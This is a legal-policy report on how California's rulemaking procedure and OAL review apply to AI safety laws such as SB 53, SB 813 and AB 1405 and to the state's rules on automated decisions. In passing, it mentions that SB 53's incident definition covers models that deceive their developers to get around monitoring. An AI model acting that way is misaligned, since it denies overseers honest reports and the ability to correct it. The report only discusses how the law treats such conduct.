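A lawsuit can also start before OAL finishes its review, and on different grounds. Earthjustice's *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) challenged CARB's fuel rules partly under the state's environmental review law. The petitioners filed it in Fresno on December 18, 2024, about two weeks before CARB sent the rules to OAL.

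### Two invented AI rules

Suppose a statute told an agency to set testing requirements for AI models that pose a serious risk of cyberattack. The agency might write either of these rules:

- **Rule A:** A developer must test any model with dangerous cyber capability before releasing it.
- **Rule B:** A developer must obtain an outside security review of any model that scores 40 percent or more on CyberTest, version 3, dated March 1, 2027.

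| Standard | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Almost certainly fails | Passes if the rule also fixes the testing conditions |
| Necessity | Easy to defend as an aim, hard to defend as a trigger | Agency must justify both the test and the score |
| Authority | Little strain | Some strain if the score catches models that pose no serious risk |
| Consistency | Little strain | Some strain if the score misses models that do |
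| Reference | No strain | No strain |
| Nonduplication | May only repeat the statute | No strain |

Rule A does not define "dangerous", "cyber capability" or "test". The California Office of Administrative Law (OAL) rejected a less vague workers' compensation rule in July 2025. In its *Decision of Disapproval of Regulatory Action* (2025), OAL objected that doctors could not tell what counted as a "secure" encrypted email system. Rule A is also circular, because it requires testing only for models that have dangerous cyber capability, and a developer can't know whether a model has it without testing.

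Rule B is much clearer, although the agency would still have to say how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and who runs the test. A model that scores 30 percent on the first attempt might score 50 percent with better tools.

The 40 percent threshold in Rule B would be harder to justify. The agency would need evidence that models scoring above it are meaningfully more useful to attackers than models scoring below it, and such evidence may barely exist for a new test. Expert opinion counts as evidence, so the agency could rely on specialists who explain their reasoning. It would not have to prove that 40 was better than 35. But if a commenter showed that a model with a score of 25 had broken into a company's network, the agency would have to address that evidence.

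That commenter could also object on consistency grounds. In *Pulaski v. California Occupational Safety & Health Standards Board* (1999), which OAL's guide cites, a court rejected a regulation's exemption for businesses with nine or fewer employees because it was inconsistent with the governing statute. If the AI statute covered every model that poses a serious cyber risk, a cutoff that exempted some of them might fail for the same reason.

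Of these two drafts, a careful agency would choose something like Rule B. Rules that rely on broad terms or an official's judgment risk failing the clarity standard. The necessity standard requires evidence, which is easiest to find for tests that researchers have already run on existing models. Both standards therefore favor a measurable trigger based on what was known when the agency wrote the rule.

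But if most new models score above 40 percent within a year, Rule B will send nearly all of them to outside review, including harmless ones. The agency would have to amend the regulation to prevent this. It can't refer to "the current version of CyberTest" instead, because OAL rejected the same approach for HyCap.

OAL's objections to CARB and the health data department were mostly that officials had discretion without stated criteria. As a middle way, the AI agency could define dangerous cyber capability as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, and list the kinds of evidence that would show it. That definition would last longer than a score, since the harm it describes doesn't depend on a particular test. But two competent testers could still disagree about whether a model meets it, and OAL might decide this gives the rule more than one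 meaning.

### For and against central review

The best argument for OAL is that it catches mistakes before they take effect. The workers' compensation rules would have imposed a $20,000 penalty for failing to keep records without requiring anyone to keep them. The regulation and the form also gave injured workers different deadlines for challenging a refusal of treatment. An agency can correct such errors in weeks, but a worker who relied on the wrong deadline could lose the right to a review.

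OAL also holds agencies to their obligations to the public. It found that the Department of Social Services had made substantive changes to its housing rules after the comment period without disclosing them. Several of OAL's objections to CARB's fuel rules repeated points that commenters had made and CARB had rejected. Companies that will soon face binding AI rules have an interest in this kind of check, as do safety groups that worry about late concessions to industry.

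The most visible effect of a disapproval is delay. CARB called the fuel disapproval routine and said it rested on technical grounds, not the merits. For the resubmission, though, it wrote an addendum of more than 90 pages to its final statement of reasons. If an AI rule contained 26 unclear provisions, the agency might spend months fixing the wording while the models it meant to regulate were already in use.

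OAL isn't supposed to judge technical choices, so its lack of technical expertise matters mostly when it reviews a rule for clarity. Its lawyers have to decide whether AI developers would understand a term, and they could object to a phrase that every engineer understands or approve a precise-looking test that measures the wrong thing. Comments from developers and researchers can help, but only if they address the wording as well as the policy.

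Defensive drafting is probably the most serious drawback of OAL review for AI rules, and the hardest to measure. An agency that expects a strict legal review may choose a number it can defend over a judgment it believes in, or put its real expectations into informal guidance. The agency makes these choices before OAL sees the rule, so they don't appear in the count of disapprovals. The low disapproval rate could mean that agencies write good rules or that they have learned how to get rules through review.

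Some legislators have tried to improve how regulations are drafted instead. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *SB 1204* (2026) describes a 2025 bill, SB 688, that would have created an office of lawyers to help agencies write regulations. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee. Others want a much stronger check than OAL. Under SB 986, introduced in 2026, most major regulations could not take effect until the Legislature passed a law approving them. For AI rules, that would lose much of the speed that delegation is supposed to provide.

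## Which AI safety rules has California left to its agencies, and must they follow the procedure?

The rulemaking procedure applies only when an agency makes a rule, and California's AI safety laws have left agencies fairly little to decide. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have had an agency reset its central threshold every year. Under SB 53, which he signed a year later, only the Legislature can change the thresholds. SB 813 gives an agency work that closely resembles rulemaking but doesn't mention a power to adopt regulations. Bills introduced on December 7, 2026, would go much further and let the state limit how much computing power companies use for AI research.

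### SB 1047 and the yearly threshold

Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating the computing threshold by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. If the agency had missed its first deadline, the original threshold would have stayed in force until the agency updated it.

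According to the digest in LegiPlex, a legislative database, the nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect. Its members would have included people from the AI industry and the open-source community, as well as experts on weapons and cybersecurity. Under the ordinary procedure, the formal steps for changing one or two numbers would have taken the agency around half of every year, not counting the board's approval.

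The power was also narrow. The agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum, which was in the bill itself, so a model that cost less would have stayed outside the law even if it had dangerous abilities. In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom made a similar complaint about the whole bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that any framework for regulating AI would have to keep pace with the technology.

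### What SB 53 left to agencies

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, initially proposed a smaller version of the same idea. In July 2025 it would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking, but legislators removed that power before the bill passed. The law instead requires the Department of Technology to review its main definitions every year and send the Legislature recommendations, the first by January 1, 2027. Because the recommendations bind no one, the department can make them without notice, comment or OAL review, but the definitions change only if legislators pass another bill.

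SB 53 also lists what the department should weigh. As far as possible, a company should be able to work out before training a model whether the law will cover it. The definitions should be simple to apply, and outsiders should be able to verify who falls under them. These aims are sensible, but they favor the law's existing thresholds, because nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists. A department that follows this list is unlikely to recommend a threshold based on tested abilities.

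The heaviest duties apply to a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year, which can leave out a new company with billions of dollars from investors and few customers. *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of reactions to the November recommendations, includes a statement from AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies. AVERI supports a change under which heavy spending on AI research would be enough to qualify a company, whatever its revenue. No agency can make this change, which would give well-funded new companies the same duties as their established competitors.

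SB 53 also sets the definition of a "critical safety incident" in the statute itself, so Newsom had to ask for recommendations to widen it instead of telling an agency to do so. Under the law as enacted, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent that breaks into another company's network and hurts nobody will often fall outside the definition, unless another part of it applies, such as the one on models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring.

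The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has one express power to adopt regulations under SB 53. It may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then follow the federal requirements instead. The office can use this power to spare companies from reporting twice, but not to add reporting requirements.

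The office also had to set up a way for developers and the public to report incidents. The California APA exempts state forms and their instructions unless the law behind the form needs a regulation to carry it out. The office can ask for the facts SB 53 lists, such as the date of the incident and why it qualifies. If the office also asked for the model's scores on cybersecurity tests, a developer could object that this added requirement needed a regulation.

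### The laws of September 9, 2026

Amendments also removed the rulemaking power from SB 813. In an early version, according to the digest on CalMatters, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and would have had to adopt regulations on those bodies' plans for reducing risk and on their conflicts of interest. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, because if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

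A later version gave the job to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which could adopt regulations and charge fees. The next version's digest dropped both powers, but that version required the commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems. According to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee, minimum standards would have covered whether a system met the requirements of California law, and advanced standards whether it substantially exceeded them.

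Under the enacted law, the Government Operations Agency writes requirements for the verifiers. The law provides for no commission and no standards for AI systems. The agency must decide what applicants have to submit, set criteria for designating them, and create procedures for suspending or ending a designation. According to GovBuddy's text, those procedures must consider grounds that include conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity.

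Applicants propose the benchmarks and methods they will use. This suits a field that changes quickly, because a verifier can replace an outdated test without waiting for the state to amend a rule. The agency's criteria would need to change only if its idea of a competent verifier did. But the state gives up direct control over the tests. Two designated verifiers could use different tests on the same model and reach different conclusions, and SB 813 has no rule for deciding which is right.

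The companion law, AB 1405, applies more widely, to everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. It requires the Government Operations Agency to create a public registry of AI auditors, set an annual fee and take reports of misconduct. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing.

AB 1405 sets out much of its detail in the statute, while SB 813 leaves more to the agency. But only AB 1405 has a clause on adopting regulations, so the agency's authority to adopt them is clearer under AB 1405.

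It will still need regulations for parts of AB 1405, including the fee, as the failed $100 charge for health data applications showed.

### Two sets of deadlines

In September Newsom gave the agency earlier deadlines than the Legislature had. The table combines the two statutes with the State of California's executive order.

| Task | Deadline in the statute | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
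| Requirements, procedures and criteria for verifiers (SB 813) | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban on audits by unregistered auditors (AB 1405) | January 1, 2029 | No change |

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have opened enrollment by January 1, 2027. The Legislature extended that deadline by two years, and Newsom then moved it up by 13 months. He couldn't move up the ban because its date is set in the statute, so there may be about a year when auditors can register but don't have to.

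The two sets of deadlines also differ in legal force. The executive order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state, so nobody could sue the agency for posting its criteria in June. But someone with a direct interest could ask a court to enforce the statutory deadline. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before either of his deadlines arrives, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, can change or drop the order. However, in a statement that the Governor of California reprinted, Becerra called the panel's work "a starting point that I will build on".

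The agency could come close to satisfying both by treating May 1 as the date for a proposal. If it published a notice of proposed action, with the full criteria, on Friday, April 30, 2027, OAL's decision would be due on September 8. This schedule assumes one round of 15-day changes and two weeks of agency work after each comment period. The criteria would then take effect on January 1, 2028, the statutory deadline. Applicants could start preparing as soon as the agency published the proposed criteria. But the agency would first have to convene the working groups that SB 813 requires and turn their advice into a draft within a few months.

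Regulations under AB 1405 would have to be on file with the Secretary of State by August 31, 2027, to take effect on October 1, the last ordinary effective date before the governor's December deadline.

### What makes a rule an underground regulation

This assumes that the SB 813 criteria must go through the procedure. That depends on the California APA's definition of a regulation (section 11342.600), its ban on underground regulations (section 11340.5), and how courts read the two together.

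In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court turned the definition of a regulation into a two-part test. The companies in the case ran boats between California ports and oil platforms in the Santa Barbara Channel. The state's labor standards office had a written policy on when state overtime rules covered crews at sea, but had never taken it through the rulemaking procedure.

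Under the test, a rule is a regulation if the agency means it to apply generally, and if it either implements, interprets or makes specific the law that the agency administers, or governs the agency's procedure. A rule that doesn't cover everyone is still general enough if it declares "how a certain class of cases will be decided". The court said that advice to one person and a decision in one dispute are not regulations. An agency may also publish a summary of its past decisions, as long as it adds no commentary.

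The policy on boat crews met both parts of the test, so it was void. But the court read the overtime rules for itself, without relying on the policy, and concluded that they covered the companies' crews anyway. A court can therefore void an underground regulation and still apply the law it interprets.

### Are the SB 813 criteria a regulation?

No court has applied the *Tidewater* test to SB 813, so this analysis relies on the statute's text. The answer differs slightly among the items the agency must publish.

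| What the agency must publish | General application? | Implements the law or governs procedure? | Likely a regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for designation | Yes, to every applicant | Yes, they define terms such as "sufficient technical expertise" | Yes |
| Procedures for suspending or ending a designation | Yes, to every designated verifier | Yes, they govern the agency's procedure | Yes |
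| Application requirements | Yes, to every applicant | Only where they add to the statute | Partly |
| Statement that publishing the criteria endorses no AI system | Yes | No, SB 813 already dictates its content | No |

The exemptions in section 11340.9 don't give the agency much basis for skipping the procedure. One covers a state agency's internal management, but SB 813's criteria affect outside firms. Another covers rules for staff who carry out audits or inspections, but only where disclosure would help people evade the law, and SB 813 requires the agency to publish its criteria. A third covers a rule that states the only legally tenable reading of a statute, but "sufficient technical expertise" has many.

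An agency lawyer who wanted to avoid rulemaking would have better arguments in SB 813 itself. The Act requires the agency to follow a process of its own: consult widely, hold working groups, publish the results online and revise them regularly as technology changes. The lawyer could argue that it would be odd for the Legislature to describe all this and also expect a 45-day comment period that it never mentions. The lawyer could add that legislators removed an express power to adopt regulations from the bill.

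The weakness in these arguments is section 11346, under which a later law can displace the procedure only if it does so expressly. SB 813 tells the agency whom to consult and where to publish, but the agency can do both and still go through rulemaking. The bill's history is also ambiguous, since legislators may have dropped the power to make regulations because they wanted informal criteria, or they may have dropped it along with the commission that was going to use it. If they meant to deny the agency any such power, its criteria would bind nobody, and it would have no firm basis for turning an applicant down.

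The definition of a regulation doesn't depend on whether people choose to come under a rule. The fee for applying for the state's health payment data went to OAL as a regulation, even though nobody has to apply. This matters because the lawyer might also point out that SB 813's scheme is voluntary. It doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier, and nobody is liable merely for failing to meet a standard under it. But a firm that wants the designation has to meet the criteria, and once designated it has to report to the agency and the Legislature every year.

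Another argument for skipping the procedure is that the criteria will only guide the agency's judgment, because SB 813 requires it to "consider" certain factors. The agency would have a fair case if it copied those factors from the statute and added nothing. It could then decide applications one by one and, as *Tidewater* allows, publish a summary of its decisions. But the first applicants would have to guess what the agency wanted, and SB 813 seems to call for more than a copy of its factors, since it directs the agency to "develop" criteria after studying existing standards.

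The case for using the procedure looks clearly stronger. Working groups are a partial substitute at best, because the agency chooses their members and doesn't have to answer objections, though it must report the groups' findings to the Legislature. Under the California APA, a small auditing firm that nobody invited could read the draft, object to it and get a written reply.

The Legislature could settle the question in one sentence, by either exempting the criteria from the procedure or telling the agency to adopt them as regulations. The bills now before it would be a natural place to do this.

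### If the agency posts its criteria without rulemaking

Probably nothing would happen at first. Firms that met the criteria would have little reason to complain, and the risk of a complaint would come from whoever lost out.

Such a firm could petition OAL to determine whether the criteria are an underground regulation. OAL can decline to take up a petition, and the agency can end the matter by certifying that it won't use the rule. If OAL issues a determination, it publishes it in the Notice Register, and any interested person has 30 days to seek review in court. OAL would be ruling on its own parent agency, but a court could still decide the question independently. The firm could also go directly to court.

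A win there would not make the firm a designated verifier. As in *Tidewater*, SB 813 would survive, and the agency would have to judge the firm's application without the criteria. The court might not strike down the criteria immediately. In *Morning Star Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (2006), the California Supreme Court found that the state's toxics department had relied on an underground regulation to charge an environmental fee to companies with 50 or more employees. But it let the state keep collecting the fee while the department went through the procedure.

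The issue could also come up in a lawsuit between private parties. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system passed an audit under a standard identified by the law is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The injured person's lawyer could try to weaken that evidence by arguing that the state never properly adopted the criteria behind it.

These risks are modest while verification is voluntary, but they would grow if the state made it mandatory. In the September order, Newsom asked for advice on requiring every large frontier developer to have designated verifiers working inside its labs. A company that didn't want them there would have a strong incentive to challenge the criteria used to qualify them. If the agency posts informal criteria in May 2027 to save time, it may give AI companies an argument against a much more important law.

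### Guidance under SB 53

The ban on underground regulations also limits what the state can do under SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list choices California faces in implementing the law, including how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and how to sort through reports of AI incidents. The state can sort the reports however it likes, since that is mostly an internal matter, but it has much less freedom over the frameworks.

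Suppose the Attorney General, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, published a model framework with 30 headings as an example for companies. If the office then treated any framework without all 30 headings as a violation, the model would meet both parts of the *Tidewater* test, and a developer could argue that the office had made a regulation without notice or comment. The office could still sue a company over an inadequate framework, but it would have to base its case on the text of the statute.

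SB 53's vaguer duties will probably become clearer slowly, through lawsuits and companies copying one another, unless the Legislature gives an agency the power to define them.

### Who would write the baseline standards

The November recommendations would change this. The Government Operations Agency prepared the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The governor's summary calls for independent testers to check models throughout training, development and deployment, alongside the state's baseline standards.

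The summary doesn't name the agency that would write the standards or the procedure for updating them, so those choices fall to the Legislature. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that Newsom presented the recommendations as a blueprint for state legislation. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised the report for leaving some design questions to lawmakers, such as who selects and pays the verifiers. Another supporter, Andrew Freedman, expects "legitimate questions about how to turn this into legislative action and rulemaking".

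The proposal departs from the system Newsom asked about in September, in which companies' safety documents would be checked against standards that a verifier considered adequate. A private verifier isn't a state agency, so the California APA would have hardly applied to its choice of standards. Once the state sets the standards itself, they are rules of general application and must go through the APA's procedure unless lawmakers write them into a statute or expressly exempt them.

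The Legislature could put a standard in a statute without notice, comment or OAL review. For instance, it could require developers to keep models under cybersecurity testing off the public internet. But it would need another bill to allow an exception for a test that requires a live connection. An agency could add that exception to its own rule in a few months, but it would first have to write the original rule, justify it with evidence and get it past OAL. An exemption from the California APA would be the quickest route, but companies and the public would have only the comment rights that the new law gave them.

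AVERI urged the governor to call a special session or act under existing authority. The AI laws described here offer little such authority. SB 53 gives no agency the power to set safety standards, and SB 813 expressly doesn't require any developer to be audited. The state would have to rely on its emergency powers or pass a new law.

On December 7, the first day of the new session, lawmakers introduced bills that could become that law. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require developers to assess and address severe threats before they release a model or use it internally. The state would assign evaluators to large frontier developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

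SB 27, by state senator Josh Becker, would delegate more. The office could limit the computing resources that companies devote to frontier AI research, delay the use of new models to automate that research, and require a minimum share of computing for reducing risk. In *RTFB*, a commentary on both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses them and notes that under SB 27 the government would decide how the limits change over time. Mowshowitz would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, fearing that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

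The office's wording could determine whether the public can comment on those limits. A limit on every frontier developer would ordinarily be a regulation, but a limit addressed to one named company would fall under the exemption for named parties. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the office might be able to limit all of them without a comment period by addressing an order to each. A court might still treat identical orders as a regulation, since together they would declare how a whole class of cases will be decided. Lawmakers can avoid the dispute by stating in SB 27 which procedure the limits must follow.

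Congress could still make much of this moot. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it when the California bills appeared.

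## What happened when rules on automated decisions went through the procedure?

Three California agencies have recently taken rules on automated systems through the full procedure. The state's privacy regulator wrote rules for businesses that let software make important decisions about people. The Civil Rights Council wrote rules on the software employers use in hiring and promotion, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rewrote its rules on self-driving vehicles. The privacy rules have the fullest public record. They took effect almost three years after the agency asked for written comments, and by the end of the process it expected the part about automated decisions to cover only a tenth of the businesses it had first meant to cover.

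### What the voters asked for

Proposition 24, which voters passed in 2020, created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, to carry out the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The CCPA directs the agency to adopt regulations on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), risk assessments and yearly cybersecurity audits. The ADMT regulations must let people opt out and find out how a business used the technology on them.

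The agency therefore had an express power to adopt regulations, which the Government Operations Agency lacks under SB 813. Opponents still argued that the agency had overstepped. The CCPA counts profiling as ADMT but leaves the agency to work out what else qualifies, so there was plenty of room for disagreement.

The agency put all three subjects into one package, along with updates to its older rules and a section on insurance companies. This avoided several separate rulemakings, but the less disputed parts had to wait for the most disputed one.

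### From the first comments to legal force

The dates below come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's web page *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, which lists each step, and the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary comments and drafting | February 10, 2023 to November 22, 2024 | 651 |
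| First formal comment period | November 22, 2024 to February 19, 2025 | 89 |
| Revision | February 19 to May 9, 2025 | 79 |
| Comments on the revised text | May 9 to June 2, 2025 | 24 |
| Answers to comments, then the board's vote | June 2 to July 24, 2025 | 52 |
| Completion of the file and OAL review | July 24 to September 22, 2025 | 60 |
| Wait for the effective date | September 22, 2025 to January 1, 2026 | 101 |

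More than 60 percent of the time passed before the agency published its notice, a period in which the California APA imposes almost no deadlines. The true share is higher, because the agency first invited comments on these subjects in 2021 and received nearly 900 pages of them, according to the transcript of its July 2025 board meeting (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). It held information sessions in 2022 and three public meetings around the state in May 2024.

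Some of this delay came from the agency being new. Its chair, Jennifer Urban, recalled that the board started work on the regulations before it had any staff or an executive director. An established agency might move faster, but one that had never regulated AI would still have to learn some of the same things.

The formal stages took 405 days, compared with 174 for the equivalent steps in the earlier calendar for a simple rule. The agency accepted comments for 113 days over the two rounds, while the law required at least 60. It extended the first round by five weeks because of the Los Angeles wildfires. It also took 131 days to revise the text, answer comments and bring the result to a vote, while the simple calendar assumed four weeks.

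OAL approved the package on the first attempt. If it used all of its 30 working days, it received the file around August 8, two weeks after the vote. The longest stage after the notice was the wait for the next quarterly effective date. If OAL had filed the rules by August 31, three weeks earlier than it did, they would have taken effect on October 1.

That wait made little practical difference because the agency had already postponed the main duties. Under the schedule in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must comply from January 1, 2027, and submit their first risk assessment information by April 1, 2028. Cybersecurity audit certificates are due between 2028 and 2030, with the largest companies first, so the smallest companies covered will certify an audit more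 than nine years after voters asked for the rule.

### The governor's letter

The board voted 4 to 1 on November 8, 2024, to open the formal process. According to Privacy World's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024), Alastair Mactaggart cast the only vote against, and Urban told critics that the formal process would let staff deal with their objections.

Written comments in the first round ran to more than 1,664 pages, according to *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules*, a report by IAPP, the privacy profession's association. On the last day of that round, February 19, 2025, 18 state legislators objected to the proposal in a letter on the Legislature's letterhead (California Legislature, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations*, 2025). The California Chamber of Commerce had drafted the letter, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy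 Agency's AI Rule* (2025) first reported and the lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed to reporters.

At the board's meeting on April 4, staff proposed narrowing the definition of ADMT and dropping behavioral advertising, which targets people using profiles of their online activity, from the rules. Mactaggart warned that the agency would "be sued repeatedly and by many parties" if it passed the rules as they stood. Urban replied that talking this way invited lawsuits, whether or not they had merit. The board provisionally agreed to staff's changes.

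Nineteen days later, Newsom wrote to the board himself. In the letter, which KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* quotes, he argued that the rules could impose substantial costs and that the agency could meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". On May 1 the board unanimously approved a much narrower text.

The board had already accepted the largest changes on April 4, before Governor Newsom sent his letter, so the order of events doesn't support the conclusion that he forced the retreat. But Newsom wrote that his office had been giving agency staff the same message for a year. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025), two people whom consumer groups regarded as allies had also left the agency: Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting, and Ashkan Soltani,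 the executive director. The public record doesn't show how much of the retreat was due to the letter rather than to private lobbying, fear of lawsuits, new personnel or the comments themselves.

The governor's letter arrived nine weeks after February 19, the deadline for anyone else who wanted the agency to consider their objections to the first draft.

### What the agency cut

The revised text of May 2025 kept the structure of the original but applied it to far fewer situations.

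| Subject | Proposed in November 2024 | Adopted in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Technology that replaces or substantially facilitates human decisions | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces them |
| Artificial intelligence | Defined, with duties attached | Not mentioned |
| Significant decisions | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and health care |
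| Behavioral advertising | Triggered risk assessments and ADMT duties | No longer a trigger in itself |
| Training of ADMT | Triggered ADMT duties | May trigger a risk assessment only |
| What businesses send the agency | Shortened risk assessments | Numbers of assessments and a sworn certification |

The change from "facilitates" to "replaces" matters most. Suppose a landlord uses software to score rental applicants, and an employee reads the scores and makes the final choice. Under the first version, the software could have counted as ADMT because it substantially helped the employee decide. Under the adopted version, it counts only if the landlord uses the score without "human involvement". Human involvement requires the employee to know how to interpret the score, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to reach a different decision. If the employee just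 approves whatever the software recommends, the software still counts as ADMT.

The revised rules still cover AI that replaces human decisions, even though the agency deleted the term "artificial intelligence" from the text. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which answers comments on the revised text, one commenter worries that companies could call their software AI and claim to be exempt. The agency replied that automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisions, including AI. Another commenter wanted to exclude AI agents that automate routine business tasks. The agency refused, reasoning that an agent making a significant decision about a person should follow the same rules as any other software.

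The definition in the automated-decision rules may last well because it depends on the job a business gives the software, so the agency didn't have to predict what AI models would be able to do. However, the agency lost the parts that dealt more directly with AI development. The original risk-assessment rules covered some training of generative models and of software that could produce deepfakes, and the final ones cover a narrower set of training uses.

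The agency made all these changes in a single 15-day round, which it kept open for 24 days. IAPP had reported in April that a further 45-day period was possible if the changes were large enough. The agency reasonably treated the changes as sufficiently related to the original proposal, since a business covered by the first draft could easily foresee that the agency might exempt it. It would have been much harder to add businesses that the notice had never mentioned. The "sufficiently related" test therefore makes it easier for an agency to narrow a rule late in the process than to widen it.

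The one-year limit, which ran out in November 2025, added to this pressure, because starting again with a new notice would have taken months. After the second round of comments, the agency made no substantive changes, only clarifications, such as stating that profiling counts as ADMT when it replaces human decisions.

### What the rules would cost

The package far exceeded the threshold for a major regulation, so the agency had to publish full economic estimates and update them after the revision.

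| Estimate | First proposal | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs to businesses over ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Direct costs in the first year | $834 million | $143 million |
| Benefits over ten years | $186 billion | $282 billion |
| Businesses that must follow the ADMT rules | About 52,000 | 5,233 |

The first-year cost figures come from Jefferson Public Radio, and the other figures come from the agency's final statement. The statement gives 5,233 as 10 percent of the businesses concerned, which implies a total of about 52,000.

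Some of the savings came from a revised assumption about cybersecurity audits rather than from changes to the rules. The agency decided that businesses should already be using a recognized security framework under existing law, so it stopped counting some of the audit work as a cost of the new rules. Spreading the audits over three years moved other costs out of the first year.

Several of the remaining numbers are educated guesses. The agency based the 10 percent figure on its own "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use ADMT, and did the same for its estimate that audits would take 25 percent fewer hours. An outsider can't check these figures without doing a survey. Public comment did improve the estimates in one respect. Executive director Tom Kemp told the board that a commenter had found a mathematical error that made the benefits look too small.

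Most of the political fight was about automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but the ADMT rules account for only 9 percent of the revised cost. That is about $448 million over ten years, or roughly $86,000 for each business covered. Cybersecurity audits account for 71 percent.

The estimated benefits are all avoided losses from cybercrime, which the agency attributes only to the audits and risk assessments. The rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) therefore have an estimated cost but no estimated benefit. The agency believes they have benefits, such as giving people more control over their information, but couldn't express them in dollars.

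### Verdicts on the result

Board members and staff described the final version as a compromise they could build on. The board adopted it 5 to 0, with Mactaggart voting in favor after having voted against opening the process. He said that "nothing's written in stone", and another member, Drew Liebert, called the rules a floor. Liebert estimated that the board had received well over 3,000 pages of comments and discussed the subject at more than ten meetings.

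Privacy and labor groups thought the agency had given up too much. In April, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, had joined unions and consumer groups in urging the agency to press on (EPIC, 2025). When the board voted, EPIC (2025) blamed "intense lobbying from Big Tech companies and others" for the weaker rules. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, speaking for a coalition of 70 labor and civil society groups, told the board that it had adopted none of the recommendations in the coalition's January letter.

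The most specific objection was that companies could evade the rules. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* predicted that they would claim humans were monitoring decisions when the monitoring was in name only. Several commenters claimed that businesses had avoided New York City's law on hiring software in this way. The agency answered that a business can't certify itself out of the rules, and that reviewers must actually analyze the output, which takes time and resources. The agency has a point about the wording, but enforcement will be difficult because an investigator would have to find out how carefully an employee read a score.

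Gig workers may have lost more than the general description suggests. Uber drivers told the board that the app decides when to send them rides, how much to pay them and whether to deactivate their accounts. The revised definition of a significant decision covers the allocation of work only for employees, so drivers who are independent contractors would probably have no right to opt out of automated ride assignment, although decisions about their pay may still count as significant.

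Business groups were divided. The California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce supported the new definition and the removal of references to AI, and asked for a single compliance date. According to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*, the industry group TechNet still considered the rules too broad and the estimated benefits inflated. The California Chamber of Commerce was harsher, accusing the board of a "rush to judgment" and of seemingly ignoring the suggestions of Newsom and the legislators (CalChamber, 2025).

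That accusation is hard to reconcile with the May revision, which gave businesses much of what they had asked for. The labor groups' complaint fits the record better, since nearly every major change reduced what businesses had to do. A few changes did the opposite. For example, the agency dropped an exception that would have let businesses refuse opt-out requests on security or fraud-prevention grounds. Research on who influences rules could examine whether the comments caused this pattern, especially since Soltani said that businesses had supplied 90 percent of the early comments.

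Nobody can yet judge the rules by their effects, since the ADMT duties don't start until January 1, 2027.

### Employment decisions

The Civil Rights Council, which writes regulations under the state's antidiscrimination laws, took a different approach to much of the same technology by applying existing bans on discrimination to automated systems. Its final rules on the use of algorithms in employment decisions, noted in PwC's *California makes waves*, took effect on October 1, 2025. Under these rules, an employer whose screening software unlawfully disadvantages older applicants can be liable much as if a manager had done the screening.

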